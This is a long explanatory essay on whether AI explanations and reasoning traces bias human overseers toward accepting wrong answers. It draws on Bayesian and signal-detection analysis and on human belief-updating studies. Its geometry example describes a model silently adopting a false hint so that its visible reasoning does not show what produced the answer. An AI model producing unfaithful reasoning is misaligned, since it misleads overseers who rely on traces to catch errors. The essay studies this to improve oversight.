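# Do model explanations and reasoning traces make human overseers update asymmetrically?

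## What overseers are shown and what asymmetric updating would be

An overseer is a person who must decide whether an AI output is right or acceptable before anyone acts on it, such as a lawyer checking a drafted contract, a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked, or a programmer reviewing code that a model wrote. Many systems give the overseer a reason along with the answer. The reason may help her catch mistakes, but it may also make her trust the answer too much, so that she accepts errors she would have caught if she had seen the answer alone.

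Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An intervention, such as adding explanations, made people better at this in seven studies, made them worse in five, and had no explicit effect in six. A narrower question behind these mixed results is whether a model's reason leads an overseer to update asymmetrically, giving evidence in the AI's favor more weight than equally strong evidence against it.

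### An answer to check

An overseer might check a model's answers to geometry problems before a publisher prints them. One problem asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Barez, Wu and colleagues give a typical six-step model response to it in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The model notes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides and that one side is missing. It then applies the Pythagorean theorem (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get 13 cm, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get the correct answer, 30 cm.

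Barez and colleagues also describe how the same response can go wrong if the user's prompt contains the false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model may copy that total into its last step. The first five steps are then as sound as before, but the answer is wrong and the text doesn't mention the hint.

The overseer should accept 30 and reject 32. With a triangle, she can check the answer by adding three numbers. Checking a long proof or a diagnosis from scratch may take as much work as producing it, so she relies on whatever the system shows her, which is seldom conclusive. The steps can look neat when the total is wrong, as with the hint, or contain an error when the total is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out the third side as 16 cm, then uses the correct 13 cm without comment and gets the right perimeter.

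### Four kinds of explanation

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. The triangle trace is unusually short. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that traces usually run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Some AI companies provide the whole trace. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek returns it alongside the answer through its programming interface, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*.

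Most commercial systems show a shortened version of the trace, called a trace summary, instead of the raw text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text. A separate model writes the summary, and the newest Claude models show it only if the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request, according to an edition of its guide that covers models up to GPT-5.5. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar "thought summaries".

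An overseer who reads a summary therefore judges the reasoning secondhand. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a single bad line of arithmetic may not count as a key idea and may be left out. Summaries can also reassure overseers without giving them anything to check. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the capital of France, and most of the roughly seventy-word summary is about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. The only support it gives for the answer is that the fact is well known.

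A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after it has fixed its answer. The overseer gets one if she asks "why 30 cm?" after the model has replied. Less obviously, she also gets one when a reasoning model includes a worked solution in its reply. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model reaches 21 in its reasoning, then starts Euclid's algorithm from the beginning in its reply. Such a solution looks just like a reasoning trace, although the model had already reached the answer when it wrote it.

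A feature attribution shows how much each input counted towards a prediction. It suits systems that score cases, such as a lender's model of who will default. The common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the inputs slightly many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. SHAP divides the gap between this prediction and the average one among the inputs, using a rule from game theory. Suppose the average applicant's risk of default is 10% and this applicant's is 25%. A SHAP chart might assign +12 points to missed payments, +5 to a short job history and −2 to income, which add up to the 15-point gap. The loan officer can see from the chart what moved the prediction, but she has to judge from her own knowledge of lending whether those inputs should have moved it so far.

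Whether traces are faithful, meaning that they record what actually produced the answer, is a separate dispute. Even a perfectly faithful trace can lead overseers to trust a wrong answer more than they should.

Institutions want overseers to have this kind of material because they expect them to correct the machine, which is hard to do without being able to interpret its output. The EU's AI Act includes two requirements to this end for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversight can interpret the output correctly, can override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on what a machine produces. Neither article specifies which kind of explanation, if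 any, a provider must supply.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates.

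Article 14 of the AI Act treats the tools for interpretation and the warning about over-reliance as separate matters. If explanations increase over-reliance, a provider who supplies more of them to meet one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Making overseers aware of automation bias may also do little to protect them from it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law focuses mainly on what providers must do and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias.

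### How far a reason should move her

To call an overseer biased, one needs a standard for how far she ought to have moved. Bayes' rule supplies it. Her prior is the probability she gives to the answer being right before she sees what the AI shows her, and her posterior is the probability she gives afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

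The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers that come with a trace like this one, divided by the share of wrong answers that do. If such traces are equally common among right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the overseer should not change her confidence in the answer, however well the trace reads.

Suppose her prior is 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Suppose also that a convincing trace accompanies 80% of the model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If she finds the trace convincing, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, so her odds should rise to 3.11 and her confidence to about 76%. The increase is small because a model that writes fluently also produces convincing traces for most of its wrong answers. If she instead treats the trace as four times as likely with a right answer as with a wrong one, her odds rise to 9.33 and her confidence to 90%.

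If she instead finds the trace unconvincing, which happens with the remaining 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is one half and she should come down to 54%. An overseer who weighs the evidence properly therefore falls by 16 points on an unconvincing trace and rises by only 6 on a convincing one. Updating is biased when the size of a step doesn't match the strength of the evidence behind it, so unequal steps alone are not a sign of bias.

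Logarithms make the comparison exact, because they turn the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

The weight w is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Updating is asymmetric when w differs between evidence for the AI's answer and evidence against it. For example, an overseer who rises to 90% after reading the convincing trace has given it a weight of about 4.8. If she gives the unconvincing trace a weight of 0.5, she falls to 62% instead of the correct 54%.

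The 90% alone doesn't show that an overseer updates asymmetrically. Another overseer might falsely believe that convincing traces accompany 80% of the model's right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. She would also be 90% confident in an answer after seeing a convincing trace. But given her belief, an unconvincing trace is equally strong evidence that the answer is wrong, and it would lower her confidence to 37%. She updates symmetrically, even though her belief about the traces is false.

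| Overseer, starting from 70% | After a convincing trace | After an unconvincing trace | Average over many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 76% | 54% | 70% |
| Overrates what a trace can reveal | 90% | 37% | 76% |
| Updates asymmetrically | 90% | 62% | 83% |

The last column is an average weighted by how often each sort of trace occurs. In this example, 74% of traces are convincing. If an overseer has a sound prior and weighs both sorts correctly, her updates cancel out on average, leaving her at the 70% she started with. An average above 70% is therefore a sign that something is wrong, but it can't identify the fault, because both of the lower rows have averages above 70%.

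The misinformed overseer's weights are also unequal when measured against the true rates, at about 4.8 upwards and 2 downwards, so a researcher who looked only at those numbers would wrongly call her asymmetric. To tell the two overseers apart, the researcher must either teach participants the true rates beforehand or ask them what they think the rates are.

### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

Papers on explanations use the word "asymmetric", or describe the thing without the word, in at least three senses.

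Confirmatory asymmetry is giving more weight to evidence for what one already believes. The overseer with a prior of 70% thinks the answer is probably right, so she gives more weight to a convincing trace than to an unconvincing one. Motivated asymmetry is giving more weight to evidence for what one would like to be true. She may want the answer to be right because rejecting it means doing the work herself, or want it to be wrong because her employer pays her for each error she finds. Psychologists studied both kinds of asymmetry long before AI systems explained their answers.

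Confirmatory and motivated asymmetry lead to the same behaviour when the overseer both expects and hopes that the answer is right, but to different behaviour when her belief and wish conflict. Suppose she thinks the answer has a 30% chance of being right but wants it to be right because she has a deadline in an hour. A convincing trace of the kind described above should raise her estimate to 36%. If she discounts evidence against her existing belief by half, she reaches only 33%. If she instead updates towards what she wants, and again treats the trace as four times likelier under a right answer, she jumps to 63% and may well approve an answer she had thought was probably wrong. The remedies also differ. Hiding the AI's answer until she has formed her own view might reduce the influence of a wish, but it could entrench a belief.

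Explanations can have unequal consequences even when the updating is not asymmetric. Suppose they make an overseer readier to accept any answer the AI gives. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With them, she accepts 90% and 67%. The same change helps her when the AI is right and harms her when it is wrong. If 70 of every 100 answers are right, she accepts 7 more right answers and about 5 more wrong ones.

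A study that reports "explanations helped when the AI was correct and hurt when it was incorrect" has so far shown only indiscriminate persuasion, meaning that an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. This can do a lot of damage. If a printed error costs the publisher ten times as much as a needless recheck, 5 extra errors far outweigh 7 rechecks saved. But the cause could simply be that the overseer counts the mere presence of a reason in the answer's favour. She would then be treating something neutral as evidence, which is a different fault from weighing real evidence unequally and would need a different remedy.

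### Discrimination and acceptance threshold

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from an AI. If we measure the harm by counting such cases, the count reflects both how well the overseer tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily she accepts answers in general. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Their review excluded studies that recorded only agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer, because neither figure measures that ability. They found no agreed set of measures among the 22 studies they included.

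Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar and hearing, offers a way to pull the two apart. Let H be the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. F is her wrongful acceptance rate. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 90% gives 1.28. Discrimination, d' ("d-prime"), is 0 when she accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The acceptance threshold, c, measures how readily she accepts answers in general, whether right or wrong. It is 0 when she leans neither way, and the further it falls below 0, the more readily she accepts.

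(Textbooks usually call F the false alarm rate. For someone checking AI output it is more natural to keep that name for the share of sound answers that she flags as faulty, which is 1 − H when each answer must be either accepted or flagged.)

For the overseer whom explanations made readier to accept, H is 80% and F is 50% without explanations, so the formulas give a d' of 0.84 and a c of −0.42. With explanations, her H is 90% and her F is 67%, so d' is still 0.84 but c falls to −0.86. Explanations have lowered her bar for accepting without changing how well she tells right from wrong.

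Her plain accuracy has changed, though, and the direction depends on the proportion of answers that are right. If 70% are right, the share of her decisions that are correct rises from 71% to 73%, but if half are right, it falls from 65% to about 62%. Two researchers could test the same person with the same explanations, and one might report that explanations help while the other reports that they hurt. Experimenters often pick the proportion of wrong answers themselves, so a reported change in accuracy can depend as much on that choice as on the explanations.

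These measures describe decisions, so they can't always distinguish asymmetric updating from a low threshold for accepting answers. Suppose the overseer with a prior of 70% accepts any answer she thinks is at least 60% likely to be right. If she weighs traces correctly, she accepts after a convincing trace (76%) and rejects after an unconvincing one (54%), so H is 80%, F is 60% and d' is 0.59. If she updates asymmetrically, she ends at 90% or 62%, both above her threshold, so she accepts everything and loses whatever information the trace held. But an overseer who weighs traces correctly and sets her threshold at 50% also accepts everything, because 76% and 54% both exceed it.

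These two people can be distinguished only by their stated probabilities before and after the trace, not by counting acceptances. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps, which can record a person's judgement before and after the advice. But if that judgement is recorded only as a choice of answer, it shows whether someone switched, not whether her probability rose from 70% to 76% or to 90%.

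### Three views of what explanations do

Researchers hold three main views about what happens when an overseer reads a model's reasons, and each view implies a definite prediction about the measures above.

On one view, a fluent explanation makes an answer look better whether it is right or wrong, so c should fall while d' stays about the same.

Others hold that overseers accept explanations that fit what they already believe. If so, overseers who already agreed with an answer would give its trace too much weight, and those who doubted the answer would give the same trace too little. Of the three views, only this one requires asymmetric updating in the strict sense. Averaging over everyone in an experiment could hide the asymmetry, because the two errors would offset each other.

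A more hopeful view is that explanations help when they make errors easy to find, because people skip checks that take too much effort. Discrimination should then improve when an explanation lets an overseer spot a mistake with less work than solving the problem herself, as when its last line reads 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. It should barely change when checking the explanation is as hard as checking the answer.

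## Whether people update asymmetrically when no AI is involved

Psychologists and economists studied asymmetric updating long before AI reasoning traces existed, and they still disagree about whether people do it. Some studies find that people update more on good news about themselves than on bad news. Others use much the same experiment and find no asymmetry, or the opposite one. This matters for overseers because asymmetric updating may occur only under rather special conditions, and because other causes can easily produce the same results.

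### How an experiment measures updating

In the usual laboratory design, a participant states a prior, receives a signal of known reliability, and states a posterior. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, explained the reliability using three gremlins who know whether an event has happened. Two always tell the truth and one always lies, and the computer picks one at random to answer yes or no. The answer is right two times in three, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 for a yes and one half for a no. Each participant heard three such answers about each event and gave a new probability after each one.

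People have little reason to report a probability carefully unless money depends on it, so experimenters pay them by a scoring rule under which honesty earns the most. The quadratic scoring rule is a common choice. A participant who reports a probability r for an event earns

prize × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the event happened

prize × (1 − r²) if it didn't

A participant who believes the probability is p maximizes her expected earnings by reporting r = p. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, set the prize at 12,000 points, worth £2. A participant who believes the probability is 70% can expect 9,480 points if she reports 70%, but 9,000 if she reports 50% or 90%.

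The rule works less well for cautious people, who report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe because this makes the two possible payments more equal. If they would also win money if the event happens, they can insure themselves by reporting a lower probability than they believe. Barron measured how far each participant's reports were distorted on questions with known probabilities, then used this to correct their other answers.

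Coutts avoided the problem with a lottery. The participant reports a probability, and the computer draws a number from 0 to 100. If the number is at least as high as her report, she gets that percentage chance of a prize. If it is lower, she wins the prize only if the event happened. Suppose she believes 60% but reports 80%, and the computer draws 70. By her own estimate, she now has a 60% chance of winning the prize, when reporting 60% would have given her a 70% chance.

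The researcher then fits an equation to the reports. It is the log-odds form of Bayes' rule with separate weights for the two kinds of signal:

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + w₁ × log likelihood ratio + error, after a favourable signal

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + w₂ × log likelihood ratio + error, after an unfavourable signal

Under Bayes' rule, δ, w₁ and w₂ all equal 1. The table shows the effect of other values of w₁ and w₂ on someone who starts at 50%, when δ is 1 and signals are right 75% of the time.

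| Weights (favourable, unfavourable) | After one favourable signal | After one unfavourable signal | After one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 75% | 37% | 63% |

A person with weights of 0.7 and 0.7 updates too little, which researchers call conservatism, but conflicting signals still cancel out because she weights them equally. A person with weights of 1 and 0.5 updates asymmetrically. One signal of each kind brings her to 63% even though the evidence is balanced, and five such pairs bring her to 94%.

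Barron also interprets δ, the weight on the prior. He reads a δ above 1 as confirmatory bias, because it exaggerates whatever the person already believed. At a δ of 1.2, someone who starts at 70% in effect starts from 73%. A δ below 1 means the person neglects the prior.

### Good news about oneself

The best-known evidence for asymmetry concerns qualities that people care about. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty. Participants estimated their rank in a group, then learned whether they ranked above or below another member chosen at random. After good news, they updated fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, they gave too little weight to the strength of the signal, updated much less predictably, and became averse to learning more. The direction of the signal made no difference in a neutral control task.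 Later authors disagree about whether the paper found an asymmetry for both intelligence and beauty, as Coutts says, or only for beauty, as Barron says.

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) asked people how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test, then gave them signals that were right three times in four. Participants gave positive feedback substantially more weight than negative feedback, and updated too little after both. In a follow-up, some of them did the same task on behalf of a robot, and both biases were much weaker. This comparison is useful because someone who simply struggles with probabilities should also struggle when doing the task for a robot.

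In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their own chance of misfortunes such as getting Alzheimer's disease or being robbed. They then told them the average for people like them and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. The researchers did not pay people for accuracy, since they would have had to wait decades to see who developed Alzheimer's.

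Psychologists usually explain such results by motivated reasoning. The standard statement is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still have to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wish affects which memories they search, which rules of inference they apply and how hard they look for flaws. Wanting to be accurate works against this, because it makes people consider more evidence and think about it longer. The wish for a particular conclusion should therefore have most influence when the evidence leaves room for argument, and there is almost no room when, for example, a coin has landed heads.

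Economists have asked what people gain by updating asymmetrically. Möbius and colleagues model someone who enjoys thinking well of herself and weighs that pleasure against the harm from the bad decisions that follow. Others suggest that confidence keeps people working or improves their health. Barron suggests that self-confidence may have benefits that optimism about external events lacks, since too much of that optimism tends to lead to harmful mistakes. In a newer experiment, Kozakiewicz (2024), *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a strong asymmetry between good and bad feedback and used a control condition to look for the cause. The results suggest that the feelings a signal produces are part of the cause.

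### Tests with money and dice

If wanting something to be true is enough to bias updating, a cash prize that depends on it should produce the bias. Barron tested this with 222 people in London and Berlin. They judged which of two urns a computer had chosen, one with five blue balls and three red or one with five red and three blue. Participants knew the prior chance of the mostly blue urn, which varied between rounds from one sixth to five sixths, and then saw five balls drawn with replacement. Some would receive £10 if the urn was the mostly blue one and 10p if it wasn't, while others would get 10p either way. A blue ball was therefore good news for those with £10 at stake and neutral for the rest, but it had the same value as evidence for everyone.

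The stake made no detectable difference. Participants without one gave blue balls a weight of 1.09 and red balls a weight of 1.16. Two groups had a stake and differed only in how the payments appeared on the page. Their weights for blue and red were 1.02 and 1.12 in one group, and 1.14 and 1.11 in the other. None of these gaps is statistically significant. Barron also compared posteriors without the equation, matching people who had the same information but different stakes. None of the 45 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce about two.

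Barron estimated the weights each person put on good and bad news, because optimists and pessimists can offset each other in an average. For most people the two weights were close, although the strength of their reactions to evidence ranged from hardly at all to more than three times as much as it should have been. The main analysis excludes the 18% of participants who most often updated in the wrong direction after a signal, but the results are similar with everyone included.

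Ten pounds is a small sum, whereas Coutts offered students at New York University $80. The study used several kinds of event. Two depended on virtual dice rolls, one on whether the student had correctly guessed a past day's temperature in New York, and one on whether she had scored in the top 15% on a maths and English quiz. A token drawn from a bag determined whether she would win the $80 if the event had happened.

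Coutts found that participants gave less weight to good news than to bad news. When they had money or pride at stake, they gave a yes a weight of 0.59 and a no a weight of 0.78. When they had neither at stake, the weights were 0.58 and 0.81. The bias was practically the same in both cases, so participants' wishes can't explain it. The payments for accuracy don't explain it either, because updating changed little when Coutts varied them between $3 and $20.

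Even for a roll of four dice, where nobody's pride is involved, a yes got less weight than a no (0.40 versus 0.89). On the quiz, students judging their own score gave a yes a weight of 0.59 and a no 0.83, while students judging a stranger's score gave them 0.71 and 0.73. From the quiz alone, a researcher would probably have concluded that students tend to be hard on themselves.

Coutts suspects that the mix of signals caused the asymmetry. The events were unlikely, so 63% of the gremlins' answers were no, and participants seem to have discounted whichever answer they heard less often. Those who heard two noes and one yes gave the yes a weight of 0.43 and the noes 0.83. Those who heard two yeses and one no gave the yeses 0.80 and the no 0.56. Coutts describes this as a new variation of confirmation bias, and it doesn't depend on what participants want to be true. It might also explain some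 of the conflict between earlier papers, which gave participants different mixes of good and bad signals.

Of the economics papers Barron counted up to that point, three found that people gave more weight to good news, three found more weight on bad news, and five, including Barron's own, found no bias due to preferences. Sorting the papers by the type of signal, by whether participants formed their own priors, or by the size of the stake doesn't separate those that found an asymmetry from those that didn't. Sorting by subject matter helps a little, since experiments that vary only money generally find no good-news effect, while those about a person's own qualities have mixed results.

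The count weights small and large experiments equally, so it doesn't measure the average size of the effect. Still, the count makes it hard to treat a good-news bias as a general feature of how people reason. The robot experiment and Kozakiewicz's later result are reasons to think the bias is real in some settings that involve people's view of themselves.

### The dispute over life risks

Psychologists were closer to agreement. According to Barron, their papers nearly reached a consensus that people give more weight to good news than to bad, based mostly on experiments like the one by Sharot and colleagues. Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) were the main dissenters, arguing in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern is a statistical artefact.

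Part of their objection concerns what counts as good news. The method compares the average risk with the participant's estimate of her own risk, but she may have reasons to think her risk differs from the average. Suppose she believes that 20% of people suffer a burglary but puts her own risk at 10% because she lives on the fourth floor. The experimenter then tells her that the average is 15%. This is good news for her, because burglary is rarer than she thought. If she keeps the same view of how her flat compares with other homes, she should lower her estimate of her own risk to about 7%. But because 15% is higher than her original estimate of 10%, the experimenter classifies the trial as bad news and counts her sensible reduction as a failure to respond to it.

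The reverse mistake can make people who think their own risk is above average look unresponsive to good news. The two mistakes don't cancel out, because people more often rate their risk of a misfortune as below average. For rare misfortunes, many of them are right, since a small group at high risk pulls the average up. More of the errors therefore make people look unresponsive to bad news. Shah and colleagues simulated unbiased people who follow Bayes' rule, and the usual scoring made them look like optimists. Using several methods across five experiments of their own, they found no evidence of optimistic updating.

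Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that the bias survives three tests designed to meet these criticisms. Jason Burton and colleagues, including some of the original critics, then tried the method on life events that are neither good nor bad. In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), they report the same asymmetry, which optimism can't explain for neutral events. This result doesn't rule out a bias in how people think about their risks, but it means that a raw difference in how far people move their estimates is poor evidence of one. The gremlin and urn experiments don't have this weakness, because the experimenter fixes the strength of each signal in advance.

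### Evidence that fits an existing belief

The experiments above looked for motivated asymmetry. In the classic demonstration of confirmatory asymmetry, which favours what people already believe, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it (*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, 1979). Everyone read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters swapped the methods so that each supported deterrence for half of the students.

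Both sides thought the study that supported their view was better done and more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more supportive, and opponents said they had become more opposed.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. If a bathroom scale shows an adult's weight as 20 kg, she should doubt the scale. Likewise, a reader with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to doubt a study that finds otherwise. Lord and colleagues accepted this, but they objected to readers then treating the study as further support for the belief that made them doubt it.

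People who see the same evidence and move in opposite directions aren't always making a mistake. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this can happen to people who follow Bayes' rule. It can happen if the meaning of the evidence depends on some further fact about which they disagree, but not if they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

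For example, two doctors each give a 50% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial rather than viral. Overnight the fever drops. Neither knows whether the nurse gave an antibiotic. They agree that the fever would drop in 40% of viral infections with or without the drug, and in 80% of bacterial infections with it but only 20% without it. The first doctor is 90% sure that the nurse gave the drug, so she expects a drop in 74% of bacterial infections. That is more than the 40% for viral ones, so she raises her estimate that the infection is bacterial to 65%. The second doctor thinks there is only a 10% chance that the nurse gave the drug, so he expects a drop in 26% of bacterial infections and lowers his estimate to 39%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and their estimates are now 26 points apart.

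Students who disagree about the death penalty probably also disagree about which researchers to trust and which methods work. The 1979 experiment didn't measure those beliefs, and it recorded changes in attitude rather than probabilities, so it can't show how much of the divergence was bias. The laboratory tasks give little support to a general confirmatory bias. Barron's preferred estimates of δ, the weight people give their priors, are all about 1, and Coutts found 0.91, which is slightly too little weight. But the experimenters in those tasks told people how reliable each signal was, while the students reading about murder rates had to judge reliability themselves. An existing belief can influence the result most when people make that judgment.

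In these experiments, what people believe and what they want to be true usually coincide, but research on climate change partly separates the two. Lazzaro, Sharot and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, found that people who doubt man-made warming revised their views after news that temperatures would probably rise less than they had thought, but not after news of a larger rise. Doubters expect a smaller rise, and almost anyone would hope for one. However, people who strongly believed in man-made warming responded more to news of a larger rise. They presumably don't want a hotter planet, so a simple preference for good news can't be the whole explanation. They may have favoured what they already believed, or trusted the scientists behind the worse forecast more. They may also have enjoyed being proved right, which would mean that a wish still influenced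 them.

### What to expect of an overseer

Much like the students with the two murder studies, an overseer who reads a reasoning trace has to judge for herself how strong the evidence is. If she has already worked out her own answer, it can influence that judgement. For example, if she found a perimeter of 30 cm, she may read a trace that ends in 30 too leniently and search one that ends in 32 for mistakes. Confirmatory asymmetry would then favour the AI only when its answer matches hers, which is most dangerous when she and the model have made the same error.

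If an overseer hasn't formed an answer, she has no belief about the problem to protect, but she may still believe that the model is usually right. Coutts's finding about the less common signal suggests that, after a long run of convincing traces, she would give too little weight to the occasional bad one. This extrapolates from an experiment with dice and gremlins, in which people heard only three signals about each event.

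An overseer should show motivated asymmetry only if she has a stake in the AI being right, so an outside checker who gains nothing from either verdict should show none. The experiments suggest that some stakes don't have this effect, since prizes of £10 and $80 didn't change how people weighed evidence. A bonus for each approved answer might therefore make an overseer approve more answers without changing her private estimate of whether they are right. A stake in her own reputation is more likely to bias that estimate, for instance if she chose the model or persuaded her colleagues to rely on it, though the experiments on self-image have conflicting results.

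## The view that explanations persuade whether the answer is right or wrong

A language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, including a wrong one. People who are guessing tend to hesitate or hedge, so the way someone explains a thing is often a useful clue to whether they know it. An overseer who judges a model the same way will treat a fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. If the model explains its wrong answers just as fluently, she will accept more right answers and more wrong ones, which lowers her criterion (c) but leaves her sensitivity (d') unchanged.

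This view requires only that the overseer overestimate how much a good explanation reveals, not that she be stubborn or want a particular answer.

### Advice from an AI no better than its users

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions with AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people who had its help. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with explained advice 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the AI more often raises their accuracy, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad.

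Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, of whom about 100 per condition passed the screening and finished. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65%. Everyone who got advice saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

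For most of the reviews, the explanation was a feature attribution that highlighted the words behind the verdict. For the law school questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for each possible answer. The arguments for right answers came from a test preparation book, and those for wrong answers imitated their tone and length so that they would sound just as good.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation as well. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

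The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes in this set were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and relied on it less afterward. If so, explanations persuade people of right and wrong answers alike only when the errors are hard to see.

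### An experiment with medical students

Bansal and colleagues recorded which answer people chose, while *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded the probability they gave each answer. In the study, 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan each worked through 15 cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was right. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and divided the points again. They earned money for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the question bank that supplied the cases, while the students scored 61.7% on a short test beforehand.

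Half of the students saw an explanation with the advice. Separately, half saw a single recommended drug and the rest saw the AI's top two with a probability for each. In one case, a 68-year-old man needed a drug to lower his blood fats after a heart attack. The AI gave 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its one-paragraph explanation compared his blood results with the recommended targets and described what each drug does.

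The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| Form of advice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

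Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. They also raised students' certainty in both cases, from 0.89 to 0.92 after right advice and from 0.84 to 0.89 after wrong advice. The certainty scale runs from 0.2 (points spread evenly over the five drugs) to 1 (all points on one drug).

Since the AI was usually right, the students with explanations scored 3.3 points higher overall. But Bansal and colleagues warned about this situation, in which the AI is better than its users. Even with explanations, students gave the right drug about 71% on average, slightly less than they would have scored by copying the AI every time. With effects of this size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than 44% of the time.

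Average accuracy is a poor measure of success for an overseer whose job is to catch errors. These explanations cause net harm if losing a point of accuracy when the advice is wrong matters more than about three and a half times as much as gaining a point when the advice is right.

Khanna (2025), in *Belief Updating under AI Advice*, did not preregister the comparison between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The three main outcomes registered were how far beliefs moved, how accurate they ended up, and how well students predicted the effect of the advice. The omission is a mild concern because the comparison is an obvious one to make, but someone should repeat the experiment with it planned from the start.

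### A multiplier on the AI's choice

Khanna and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an explanation multiplies the weight a student gives to the AI's choice. In odds, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × 4μ / (1 − μ) × m

The odds are for the AI's recommended drug against the other four combined, and μ is the AI's accuracy. If the recommended drug is right, the AI names it with probability μ. If another drug is right, the AI names the recommended drug with probability (1 − μ)/4, under the model's assumption that the AI's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong drugs. The likelihood ratio is the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 10.8 when μ is 73%.

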